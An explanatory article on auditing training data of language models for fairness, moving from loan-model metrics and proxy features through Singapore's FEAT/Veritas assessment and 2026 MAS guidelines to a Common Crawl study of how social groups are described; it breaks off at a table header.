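# Auditing the training data of language models for fairness

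## Fairness checks on feature-based models, and how a language model is trained

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions are based on patterns in a very large amount of text, and companies then adapt the program with smaller, purpose-made datasets. Banks, hospitals and employers use such models to draft letters, summarise files and advise on decisions about people, and the models may treat some groups worse than others. A data audit investigates this by examining who appears in the training data, how the text describes them and what the developer removed. An output audit tests the finished model's answers for differences between groups.

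Auditors developed their methods on simpler models that score loan applicants or rank job candidates from a short list of facts.

### A loan model with five inputs

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. It gathers records of past loans, with five facts about each borrower: income, existing debts, years in the current job, postcode and sex. Each of these is a feature, a named input variable that a conventional model uses to make a prediction. A training procedure finds the weights that best predict the recorded repayments from the five features. The resulting formula turns an applicant's five values into a score, and the bank approves everyone who scores above a cut-off.

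The model uses only those five columns to assess an applicant, so a reviewer can begin by listing them and asking whether each belongs there. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) treats income, employment and debts as likely to be legitimate inputs in lending. It accepts postcodes for flood insurance, where they carry information about terrain and past floods, but questions their use in university admission, where they give no information about merit and are probably proxies for race or social class. Whether an input is legitimate depends on what the model is used for, so someone has to argue the case again for each model.

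Sex is an easy feature to handle. It is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as race, age or religion, for which unjustified differences in treatment are forbidden or suspect. The usual response is to delete the column, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". The corresponding theory in US law is disparate treatment, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes as the use of demographic information, or proxies for it, in making decisions. The other legal theory, disparate impact, concerns neutral-looking processes whose results differ by group. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a text for Stanford's MSE 125 course, calls inspecting the feature list the easiest check to do and the hardest to defend.

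### Comparing outcomes by group

To see why, a reviewer has to look at the decisions. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, A for the applicant's group, and Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b)$$

In a hypothetical example, the bank receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model approves 600 of the men and 420 of the women. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so demographic parity fails by 18 percentage points.

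The four-fifths ratio sets a looser standard. It divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\min_a P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a)}{\max_a P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a)}, \qquad \text{with a pass at } 0.80 \text{ or above}$$

Here the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, so the model fails the four-fifths rule. With 600 men approved, it would have to approve at least 480 women to pass. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer, Dudík and colleagues, 2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of this rule.

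The rule comes from hiring. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), publishes it as a rule of thumb in guidelines that date from 1978. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If the bank had received ten applications from each group and approved six men and four women, the ratio would be 0.67, and approving one more woman would raise it to 0.83. With a thousand applications in each group, the 18-point gap is about eight times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation.

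The rule's legal basis in the United States has weakened this year. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit rules (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Under that test, a lending practice could break the rules through its effects, even without intent to discriminate. The change took effect on 21 July, and a lawsuit against it will not be fully briefed until January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the hiring guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the civil rights statute. The EEOC's agenda projected a rule for November that would rescind parts of the guidelines, but the National Law Review reported that no final rule had yet appeared. The ratio can still be used as a measurement, and Sharma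 describes lenders computing it under the name "adverse impact ratio".

Demographic parity also has critics on technical grounds. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections from earlier work. A lender could meet the requirement by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, so long as the percentages matched. And if repayment really does differ between the groups, the requirement rules out even a perfect predictor. They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares like with like. Among people who would repay, approval rates must match across groups, and among people who would default they must match too:

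$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b, Y = y), \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

A weaker version, equal opportunity, imposes the condition only on those who would repay.

The bank could either pass or fail this test with its 600 and 420 approvals. The table gives the men's figures and two hypothetical sets of figures for the women.

| Group | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would default | Of these, approved | Total approved |
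|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 560 (70%) | 200 | 40 (20%) | 600 |
| Women, case 1 | 440 | 308 (70%) | 560 | 112 (20%) | 420 |
| Women, case 2 | 800 | 392 (49%) | 200 | 28 (14%) | 420 |

In case 1, the model satisfies equalized odds exactly, and the whole gap in approvals comes from a difference in repayment. In case 2, women repay just as often as men, yet a woman who would repay has a 49% chance of getting a loan, compared with 70% for a man who would repay. The bank needs repayment data to tell which case applies, but it never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid.

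Case 1 may also be unfair. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan warn in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) that the outcome variable may reflect past injustice. If women in case 1 defaulted more often because earlier lenders had charged them higher interest, a model with equal error rates would perpetuate that injustice.

None of these formulas includes income, postcode or any other feature. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they use only decisions, outcomes and groups. They prove that no such test can distinguish between certain situations that have different causes and may call for different verdicts on fairness. A reviewer who finds a gap with a group measure therefore goes back to the feature list to explain it.

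### How a postcode keeps the gap

Now the bank deletes the sex column and retrains the model on the remaining four features. Suppose that all the applicants live in one of two postcode areas. North has 800 of the men and 200 of the women, and South has 200 of the men and 800 of the women. The new model approves 66% of applicants from North and 36% from South, with no difference between men and women within either area.

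- Men: 66% of 800 plus 36% of 200 is 528 + 72 = 600.
- Women: 66% of 200 plus 36% of 800 is 132 + 288 = 420.

The approvals and the ratio of 0.70 are the same as before, although the model no longer has an entry for sex. The postcode has become a proxy, an input that is correlated with a protected attribute but is not one itself.

The split by sex is invented, and few real postcodes are so uneven. A correlation between postcode and race is more realistic. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose training data contain nothing about skin colour. Its system learns that people in one postcode tended to default, and if that postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans to its residents harms people of that origin.

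The more closely the remaining features correlate with the deleted one, the more of the gap remains. If the new model had approved each area's residents at the average of their old approval rates (56.4% in North, 45.6% in South), it would have approved about 542 men and 478 women, a ratio of 0.88, which passes the four-fifths test. One imperfect proxy preserves only part of the pattern, but a real lender rarely has only one. The *Classification* chapter gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A single signal like this is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can identify sex much more accurately. Deleting the sex column then leaves the model's behavior essentially unchanged.

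Lenders therefore screen their inputs for proxies. Emily Black and colleagues found, in work that Sharma summarises, that they combine human review with ad hoc statistics, and that institutions often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Sharma, whose employer, the lender Upstart, funded the research, proposes a more uniform test. For each value or range of a feature X, compute the share of people who belong to the group in question (Z = 1), and flag the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

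$$\max_{X} P(Z = 1 \mid X) \ge T, \qquad T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the strength of evidence the lender chooses to require, measured as how many times more likely a value must be among group members than among everyone else. In the invented bank, π is 0.5, so with B = 3 the threshold is 0.75. The test flags the postcode because South is 80% women.

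The adjustment for π matters for small groups. Without it, a flat cut-off of 95% would require evidence of strength 19 for a feature to count as a proxy for a group that makes up half the population, and about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. Applied to a well-known census dataset, the test picks out "Husband" in the relationship column as a proxy for male, which a human reviewer could miss in a list of several hundred variables. Sharma acknowledges that the test examines only one feature at a time, so several features can each pass even though together they reveal the group.

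Removing a proxy also reduces accuracy. In Californian survey data from 2018, Sharma's test flagged educational attainment as a proxy for one racial category in a model that predicted income. Removing that column lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. A bank can weigh this kind of loss against the gain in fairness because it knows which column it removed.

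### The stages of training a language model

The raw material of a language model is text, and it enters at several stages under the control of different parties.

The developer first collects text from web pages, books, computer code and encyclopedias. Much of the web text comes from outside bodies such as the nonprofit Common Crawl, which chooses the pages its software copies. The developer then filters the documents, using automatic rules or classifiers to decide which to keep. The survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) lists removing discriminatory and harmful content among the purposes of this filtering. The remaining text is the pretraining corpus. The developer controls what it contains, and the people who wrote the text or are described in it usually have no say.

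Next comes pretraining. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given those before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where x_t is the token that actually comes next. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the real text. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does in the corpus, training pushes the probability of "she" up in that position. Nobody has to mark the sentence as having anything to do with sex. The developer again has control, through the choice of how much weight each source gets and how many times training passes over it. The product is a foundation model, one that others can adapt to many uses.

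A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on a much smaller dataset, in this case of requests paired with good answers. Employees, contractors or other language models write the answers, following the developer's instructions. Chu and colleagues warn that stereotypes in these examples can pass into the model's responses.

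Preference data come next, records of which of two or more answers a rater judged better. From these the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score r. In a common design, the scores have to fit the raters' choices according to

$$P(\text{rater prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a higher score makes a preference more likely. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Raters may be people or other models. The developer recruits them and writes their guidelines, but individual judgements fill whatever the guidelines leave open, and Chu and colleagues count those judgements among the sources of bias.

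The deployer, the organisation that uses the model, carries out the last stage of training. A bank, for example, might fine-tune the model on several thousand of its own past loan memos. These memos are the only training data the bank fully controls, because it chose them and can read them all. It usually cannot read the data the developer used earlier, even if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Only open-data models have their training data published.

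### Two sorts of harm

The obvious harm a loan model can do is to refuse loans it should have approved. This is a harm of allocation, in which someone goes without money, a job or medical care. Because a language model produces prose, it can also do harms of representation, by demeaning a group, stereotyping it or leaving it out. Chu and colleagues cite an investigation in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation for a Kelly and a Joseph. The letters described Kelly as warm and amiable, and Joseph as a natural leader. Comparing approval rates would not detect this difference, because the letters don't approve or refuse anyone. But if an employer relies on them to fill a management post, the harm of representation can lead to a harm of allocation, because Kelly may not get the job.

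The bank in the invented example could trace its gap to postcode because postcode was one of the four columns left to inspect. A pretraining corpus has no such columns. Information about sex is in pronouns, first names, job titles, obituaries and jokes, and information about race, age and religion is similarly scattered through billions of sentences that people wrote for other purposes.

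## Singapore's fairness questions for banks, put to a language model

In November 2018, when banks' decision models ran on columns of customer data, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles for using them responsibly. MAS is the country's central bank and financial regulator. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018) carries the announcement. FEAT stands for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Four of the principles concern fairness, and McCalman (2021), in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, sets them out. In slightly plainer words:

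1. Decisions that rely on AI or data analytics should not systematically disadvantage any person or group, unless the firm can justify those decisions.
2. The firm should be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs.
3. The firm should regularly review its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias.
4. The firm should regularly review the decisions as well, to check that the models behave as it intended.

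MAS uses the phrase "personal attributes", which in the Veritas examples below covers sex, marital status and nationality. No principle forbids using them. ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints the requirement about personal attributes under the heading "Justifiability", so a bank may keep a sex column if it has a good enough reason. Under fairness through unawareness, the bank would have to delete the column whatever its reason.

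As McCalman points out, "systematically disadvantaged" has no agreed definition, and the principles don't specify which fairness measure a bank should use. MAS therefore formed Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and AI firms, to turn the principles into a procedure.

### The Veritas assessment

*Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (Li, 2021), a set of slides by an MAS official, lists the five parts of the procedure. In part A, the bank describes the system's objectives and context. In part B, it examines the data and models for unintended bias, and in part C, it measures disadvantage. In part D, it justifies the use of personal attributes. Part E covers how the bank monitors the system once it is running.

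The parts contain 18 questions in total. The people who design, build and run the system write the answers, and an independent assessor then judges how well the system fits the principles. McCalman works for the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that helped develop the method. McCalman explains that the bank has to "stake a claim" by stating its own fairness objectives, because the method does not impose a definition of fairness. The bank should preferably do this while it is still designing the system, and it must then produce evidence that it meets the objectives. The designers left the definition open because people disagree about what is fair. In hiring, for example, some people think a gender quota is fair and others think it is fairer to hide applicants' gender, and no formula settles the matter. An outsider who reads the assessment can dispute the bank's objectives or its evidence for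 meeting them.

This arrangement has a weakness, since a bank can choose an objective it already meets. McCalman hoped banks would publish their assessments so others could object, but the method was voluntary. The consortium revised the method in February 2022 and released open-source software for it, according to Mondo Visione (2022).

### Answering for sex and postcode

PyPI's *veritastool* documents the software's credit-scoring example, which treats sex and marital status as the protected attributes. The user sets a fairness threshold and states that the concern is with eligible applicants and that the decision significantly affects them. The software measures fairness by equal opportunity and accuracy by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good borrowers the model approves and the share of defaulters it refuses. It then runs a leave-one-out analysis, removing one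 protected attribute and recalculating both measures.

The invented bank can follow the same steps. When women repay as often as men, its model approves 952 of the 1,600 good borrowers (59.5%) and refuses 332 of the 400 defaulters (83%), so its balanced accuracy is 71.3%. Deleting the sex column did not change the approvals, because postcode acted as a proxy for sex. Suppose the bank now deletes postcode too and gets the figures in the last row.

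| Model | Men who would repay, approved | Women who would repay, approved | Gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five features | 70% | 49% | 21 points | 71.3% |
| Without sex | 70% | 49% | 21 points | 71.3% |
| Without sex and postcode | 60% | 56% | 4 points | 69.5% |

The sex column adds nothing to accuracy, so the bank has no case for keeping it. Postcode is harder to judge. Without it, the bank would lend to 56 more women and 80 fewer men who would repay, and it might approve 76 people who would default instead of 68. The bank may argue that postcode carries real information about local jobs, and the assessor can weigh that argument against the 17 points postcode adds to the gap.

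A bank can also have good reason to keep an attribute. *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (Jamieson and Lai, 2021) describes a simulated study that HSBC ran for Veritas on the marketing of unsecured loans. Lenders had historically approved a smaller share of foreign nationals. The study found that ignoring nationality would lead to more rejections among them, whereas a system that included it could adjust their threshold. HSBC could defend using nationality because it knew exactly where the attribute entered the model and what happened without it.

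### The same questions about a credit memo

Suppose the bank uses a language model to draft its credit memos, the two or three pages that a loan officer reads before deciding. The officer uploads the application form, six months of bank statements, a letter from the employer and notes of a phone call. The model returns a summary, a description of the risks and a recommendation. The bank bought the model from a developer and fine-tuned it on several thousand of its own old memos.

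The bank must also ask which personal attributes the system uses. For the loan model, one list of columns was enough to answer this, because the model learned from those columns and then used the same ones for each applicant. The memo-writing model learns from one body of text and reads another, so the bank has to check both. It can remove the box for sex from the application form, but the employer's letter may still say that "she" returned from maternity leave in March. Even if the officer blacks out every such word, the model may phrase its advice according to what it learned from old memos, in which staff perhaps called men "established" and women "well supported by family".

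The table puts the Veritas questions, in condensed form, to this system.

| Original question | Does it still have an answer? | Nearest question about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for, whom could it harm, and what does its owner count as fair? (A) | Yes for memo writing. The underlying model has no single purpose. | For which uses did the developer select this text, and is lending like any of them? |
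| Do the data contain unintended bias? (B) | In part. The bank can read its own memos but usually not the pretraining corpus. | Who appears in the text, how does it describe them, and whose writing did the filters remove? |
| Which groups does the system disadvantage, and by how much? (C) | Only if the bank links each memo to a decision, since prose has no approval rate. | Do the example memos describe men and women with similar finances differently? Did raters prefer answers that do? |
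| Which personal attributes are inputs, and what justifies each? (D) | No complete list exists. Names, pronouns and life events can all reveal an attribute. | How often do words for a group occur near words about debt, reliability or default, and can the owner defend keeping those passages? |
| What happens to accuracy and fairness without one attribute? (D) | Not for pretraining: the corpus has no column to delete, and each trial would require a new model. | Do the memos change if the bank fine-tunes again without one batch of examples, or with names and pronouns swapped? |
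| Does anyone check that the system still works as intended? (E) | Yes, but the supplier may replace the model underneath it. | Which data went into this version, and what has changed since the last? |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, not MAS's wording. The principle about personal attributes refers to "input factors", a phrase that does not easily cover a sentence in a web page that a developer copied years ago. The demand to review "data and models" applies to training text much more easily, because that text is data used to build a model. A bank could reasonably read it as covering the fine-tuning memos without any new rule.

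The bank can also check and correct those memos much more easily than the rest of the training data. It could take 200 of them, match men and women on income and debts, and have two people read them for differences in tone. It could then rewrite the bad ones. For the pretraining corpus, the bank depends on what the developer tells it.

### The argument that no general-purpose model can be fair

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) think the problem goes deeper than missing disclosure. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (large language models), they examine the established definitions of fairness and argue that each either makes no sense for a general-purpose model or cannot be achieved in practice.

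Singapore's fairness questions for banks start with deleting sensitive attributes from the data. When couples complained that the Apple Card gave wives far lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which ran the card, replied that it did not base decisions on gender. A language model's developer cannot offer that defence, because such attributes are hard to remove from text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a woman named Alice, who had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" to remove her national origin leaves the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with "a country" fixes the grammar, but readers can no longer infer that Alice probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. If the story follows her to other places, her origin may explain much of what she does there.

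Alice's sentence names the attribute, but much of the information is harder to find because it lies in how people write. Anthis and colleagues cite work in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models guessed personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles, and a study linking frequent use of "I" and other first-person pronouns to lower social status. In Spanish or German, where nouns have gender, an editor trying to remove every sign of gender would have to invent vocabulary. The writers might also object to the changes.

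The credit memo has the same difficulty as Alice's sentence about Portugal, even if most sentences lose less meaning in a light edit and a developer's edits need not be perfect. Suppose an applicant's income falls for four months during maternity leave and then recovers. If the memo can't mention the leave, the officer sees an unexplained drop in earnings, and the deletion harms the person it was meant to protect.

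Group measures, such as demographic parity and equal opportunity, require a definite population, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. For example, the invented bank's model without the sex column approves 66% of applicants from North and 36% from South, and the ratio came out at 0.70 because the men lived mostly in North and the women mostly in South. In a city where men and women were spread evenly over two such areas, the same model would approve 51% of both men and women, a ratio of 1.00. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population to which someone might apply it. The usual solution is to check a model for one place, such as a single court district, but that isn't possible for a model that drafts emails, screens CVs and explains blood tests for users in many countries.

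Which attributes a model should ignore also depends on the task. A lender may want a model to ignore sex, but a doctor needs it to take account of sex and pregnancy, and someone writing an email about an argument at work may want it to consider the gender dynamics. Removing everything that is sensitive in some setting would leave the model of little use in any setting. Selective removal also has a poor record. Researchers tried to remove gender from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, but Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that the treated words mostly kept their old neighbours, so the bias was hidden rather than removed.

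Anthis and colleagues argue that fair components do not guarantee a fair system, a point they credit to Dwork and Ilvento. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants who pass two checks. Each check passes 50 of every 100 men and 50 of every 100 women, so each satisfies demographic parity. If the two checks pass mostly the same men but mostly different women, 40 men might pass both while only 10 women do. Women would then get loans at a quarter of the men's rate, and testing each check separately would not reveal this. A language model used by a bank is a similar composite, in which a reward model shapes the answers of a pretrained model, the bank fine-tunes the result, and a loan officer acts on its answers.

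### How much of this applies to a data audit

A data audit can still handle the Portugal example because it does not try to remove information about sex or origin from the text. The auditor can leave Alice's sentence alone and count how often, and in what contexts, the Portuguese appear. The harder cases remain a problem, because a count of explicit mentions will miss sentences by Portuguese authors who never mention Portugal.

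The auditor must also decide what the count ought to be. Anthis and colleagues raise the open question of whether search results for "CEO" should show equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among real chief executives where the user lives. A corpus in which 80% of the chief executives are men would fail the first standard but might pass the second. Veritas requires the owner to state an objective first, and an audit of text can do the same. If the bank claims that applicants with the same finances get the same description, then a difference in tone between men and women in the old memos counts against those memos, whatever the share of women in the workforce.

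The objection about populations is much weaker when one bank uses the model for one purpose. The bank's applicants are a definite group, the officer makes definite decisions about them, and the bank can calculate approval rates as it always did. It would learn whether lending with the memo writer is fair to these applicants, but not whether the model is fair in general, which the bank doesn't need to know.

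The point about composition is the most serious problem for a data audit. A corpus that passes every count, combined with a faultless set of example memos, could still produce a model that writes unfair memos. The reverse is also possible, because later training may suppress a skew the model picked up from the web. An auditor who has seen only the data can tell the bank where to look and what to repair, but has no basis for certifying the finished product.

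The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the difficulties, and that they have not measured how far a real system could satisfy the existing ones. Their argument doesn't rule out a system that, in one particular use, falls short of those definitions by a small enough margin for a bank to accept.

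Anthis and colleagues also propose that developers tell outsiders more about training data, and that companies deploying models share information on how people use them and how the models respond to real requests. They worry that "quality" filters may shut out some groups' writing, which is clearly a question for a data audit. They want evaluators to study particular uses and their harms, and have little faith in "trick tests", such as whether a model links a pronoun to the right profession. Since nobody can study every use by hand, they suggest working with the people affected and using AI to generate test requests, simulate users and grade answers. They warn, however, of "bias all the way down". A grader that shares the model's biases would miss the same faults.

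### The 2025 draft and the 2026 guidelines

MAS has meanwhile broadened its focus from fairness to the management of AI risk as a whole. On 13 November 2025 it published draft guidelines for all financial institutions. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) lists their scope as oversight, risk management systems and policies, controls over the life cycle of an AI system, and the capabilities a firm needs. According to *Singapore*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the guidelines were to complement the FEAT principles, so the four fairness principles would stay in place.

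For a bank that buys its language model, the important part of the draft was about suppliers. If a supplier discloses too little, the draft pointed to "compensatory testing", in which the bank runs its own tests to make up for the missing information. In the memo example, the bank might submit the same file under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the results. This could show that the model treats the two differently, but not whether the cause was the web text, the raters or the bank's own memos, and the bank can correct only the memos.

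The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body for financial firms, objected in its reply to the consultation. It argued that risk comes from how a model is used, not from the model itself, and that banks see little of their suppliers' training data.

Anthis and colleagues would agree with much of the first argument, since they also hold that fairness depends on the use. A model that drafts party invitations for a bank's staff carries little of the risk it would carry drafting credit memos. But if twenty banks build memo writers on one foundation model, and that model learned from its training data to describe some group as unreliable, all twenty memo writers may do the same. Each bank's use determines how much harm follows, but the common cause is in the model. ASIFMA's complaint about training data fairly describes what banks can see, but it is at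 least as good a reason to ask more of suppliers as to ask less of banks.

In March 2026, while MAS was considering the replies, it released a toolkit with a handbook on AI risk management, which covers generative AI and AI agents as well as older kinds of model, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations: clear accountability for AI risks, management of those risks across the AI life cycle, management of third-party AI risks, and effort in proportion to the risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a financial institution is accountable for the AI in its services even if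 a third party developed, operates or provides that AI. A bank therefore can't excuse an unfair memo on the grounds that it never saw the model's pretraining corpus.

Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the MAS guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes the 2027 requirements as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 requirements as covering life cycle controls and capability. Checks on a model's data would ordinarily belong with the life cycle controls, so a bank that starts using a memo writer today has almost two years before those controls apply. Tan adds that MAS will consult again in 2027 on whether firms need further guidance about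 AI agents.

### Letting a feature-based model decide

A simpler option for a bank that doesn't want to wait, or to argue with its supplier, is to keep the old loan model for the decision and use the language model only to write. The loan model scores the applicant on income, debts and years in the job. The language model receives the score, the decision and the main reasons, and turns them into readable prose.

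This is a good design, and probably the right one for many lenders. The list of features still exists, so the bank can answer the Veritas questions on personal attributes in the original way, with a leave-one-out table like the one above. Nothing in the pretraining corpus can change the score. The bank can also keep the applicant's name, letter and phone notes away from the language model, which then has much less information to stereotype from. The bank loses any useful information in those documents, such as the reason for a four-month drop in income, but a careful lender can recover some of it by adding a feature for documented leave.

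The protection holds only if the language model does nothing but write. If the bank also has it read the statements and fill in the income column, its mistakes become inputs to the loan model. If it misses irregular earnings more often than monthly salaries, people who live on irregular earnings will get lower scores from a formula that looks neutral.

Bias in the memos more often affects decisions in borderline cases. Suppose the loan model approves 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, and refers another 100 of each to an officer, who reads the memo before deciding. If the memos are a little warmer about the men, the officer might approve 60 of them and 40 of the women. The totals are then 560 and 540, a ratio of 0.96, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. Among the referred applicants alone, the ratio is 0.67. This gap comes from the wording of the memos, so the feature list can't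 explain it, and the bank would find it only by counting the referred cases separately. The bank could prevent the problem by having the officer decide before the memo is written, but the officer would then have to read the file without help.

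## Counting social groups in Common Crawl

A bank that can't read its supplier's pretraining corpus can still read Common Crawl, the web archive that much of the corpus probably came from. The archive is run by a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Its crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, has been running since 2008, and anyone can download the results free. The latest batch holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

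Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). The organization estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. Outsiders can't check that estimate, because many developers keep their training data secret and some, including Alphabet and Meta, also run their own crawlers.

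The archive is not a representative sample of the web. The crawler skips sites whose owners refuse it and prioritizes pages near the web's well-linked core, and Common Crawl acknowledges that English is over-represented. Developers also filter the pages before training, so a count in Common Crawl describes the raw material of many models but only roughly describes the data any one of them learned from.

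### Finding sentences about people

Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled more than 3 million English documents from Common Crawl for *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*. They wanted to find sentences that mention members of protected groups and measure regard, which is whether a sentence describes those people positively, negatively or neutrally.

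The team began with 97 keywords in ten classes. Of these, 63 are for nationality, seven are for race and ethnicity (African, Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Latino and white), and five are for religion. The rest cover disability, gender and sexuality, diet, wealth, fertility, weight and place of residence. The team drew the classes from the diversity policies of international companies, used a language model to suggest keywords, and edited the list by hand.

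Any group without a keyword is left out of the rest of the analysis. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they left out age, marital status and political belief, so their results wouldn't help a lender check for bias against older applicants. The religion list has no entry for Sikhs, and the race list has none for Native Americans. The gender list contains "female" and "male" but not "woman", "man" or any pronoun, so "the nurse finished her shift" doesn't count as a mention of a woman.

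Keywords also match sentences that aren't about social groups, such as those containing "blind date", "poor reviews", or a photographer named Christian. Filtering out these false matches is called word sense disambiguation. The team wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity", and used Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight language model, to label whether the keyword had that meaning in each of 1,000 sentences. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels, because running Mixtral on every sentence would cost too much.

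The small model agreed with Mixtral at an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.59. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If both models accept half the sentences, p_e is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.59 means that they agree on about 80% of them. On a small set of keywords, kappa was not much higher among human annotators or between humans and the models, ranging from 0.56 to 0.70. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from sentences that are ambiguous even to people.

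Some false matches remain. "Collar" ranks among the words most typical of sentences about white people, almost certainly because of "white-collar". Missed references are harder to spot. The team treated uncertain answers from Mixtral as "no", which drops indirect references to a group.

### Judging regard

The team had another Mixtral model label the remaining sentences for regard, and again trained a small classifier to copy its labels. The instructions defined positive regard by good character, ability or achievement, and negative regard by bad character, lack of ability or crime. Anything without a clear slant was neutral.

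The classifier reached a micro-averaged F1 score of 0.91 and a macro-averaged score of 0.82. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's labels that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. A micro average pools all the decisions, while a macro average gives each category equal weight, so the lower macro score suggests more mistakes on the less common categories. Two Mixtral models checked the test labels behind both scores, and no human judged regard. If Mixtral labels sentences about some nationality too negatively, a classifier that has the same bias will score well.

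Example sentences from the study show how hard it is to label sentiment. The classifier labels one sentence negative because it says the description "people have of her is that she is overweight and unattractive", but the writer is reporting other people's opinion and may not share it. Another sentence, which begins "Although she was overweight, he still loved every part of her", is labelled positive even though "although" implies that her weight is a defect.

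Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose it catches 80% of negative sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others. For a group with 20% negative sentences, it flags 16% + 4% = 20%, which matches the true rate. For a group with 4%, it flags 3.2% + 4.8% = 8%. The first group's rate then appears to be 2.5 times the second's instead of five times, and most of the sentences flagged for the second group aren't negative.

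### What the study found

To find the words associated with each group, Udagawa and colleagues started from a measure based on frequency alone. For a word w and a group a, it compares the word's rate in sentences about that group with its average rate across the class:

$$F(w,a) = \frac{p(w \mid a)}{\text{mean of } p(w \mid a') \text{ over all groups } a' \text{ in the class}}$$

If "hospitality" appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences about Arabs and averages 1 in 1,000 across the race class, F is 3. This measure mostly turned up the obvious, such as "Palestinian" and "Lebanon" for Arabs. The team therefore added the regard label r:

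$$S(w,a,r) = \min\left(F(w,a),\; \frac{p(r \mid w,a)}{\text{mean of } p(r' \mid w,a) \text{ over the three labels}}\right)$$

The three probabilities add up to 1, so their mean is one third, and the second ratio is three times the share of such sentences with label r. Taking the minimum means a word scores highly only if it is typical of the group and usually comes with that kind of regard. The team tested the score against SeeGULL, a published collection of national stereotypes. In the better of two tests, the top 500 words for each nationality included 47% of the listed stereotypes, compared with 25% when words were ranked by frequency alone.

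The table gives some of the highest-scoring words.

| Group | With positive regard | With negative regard |
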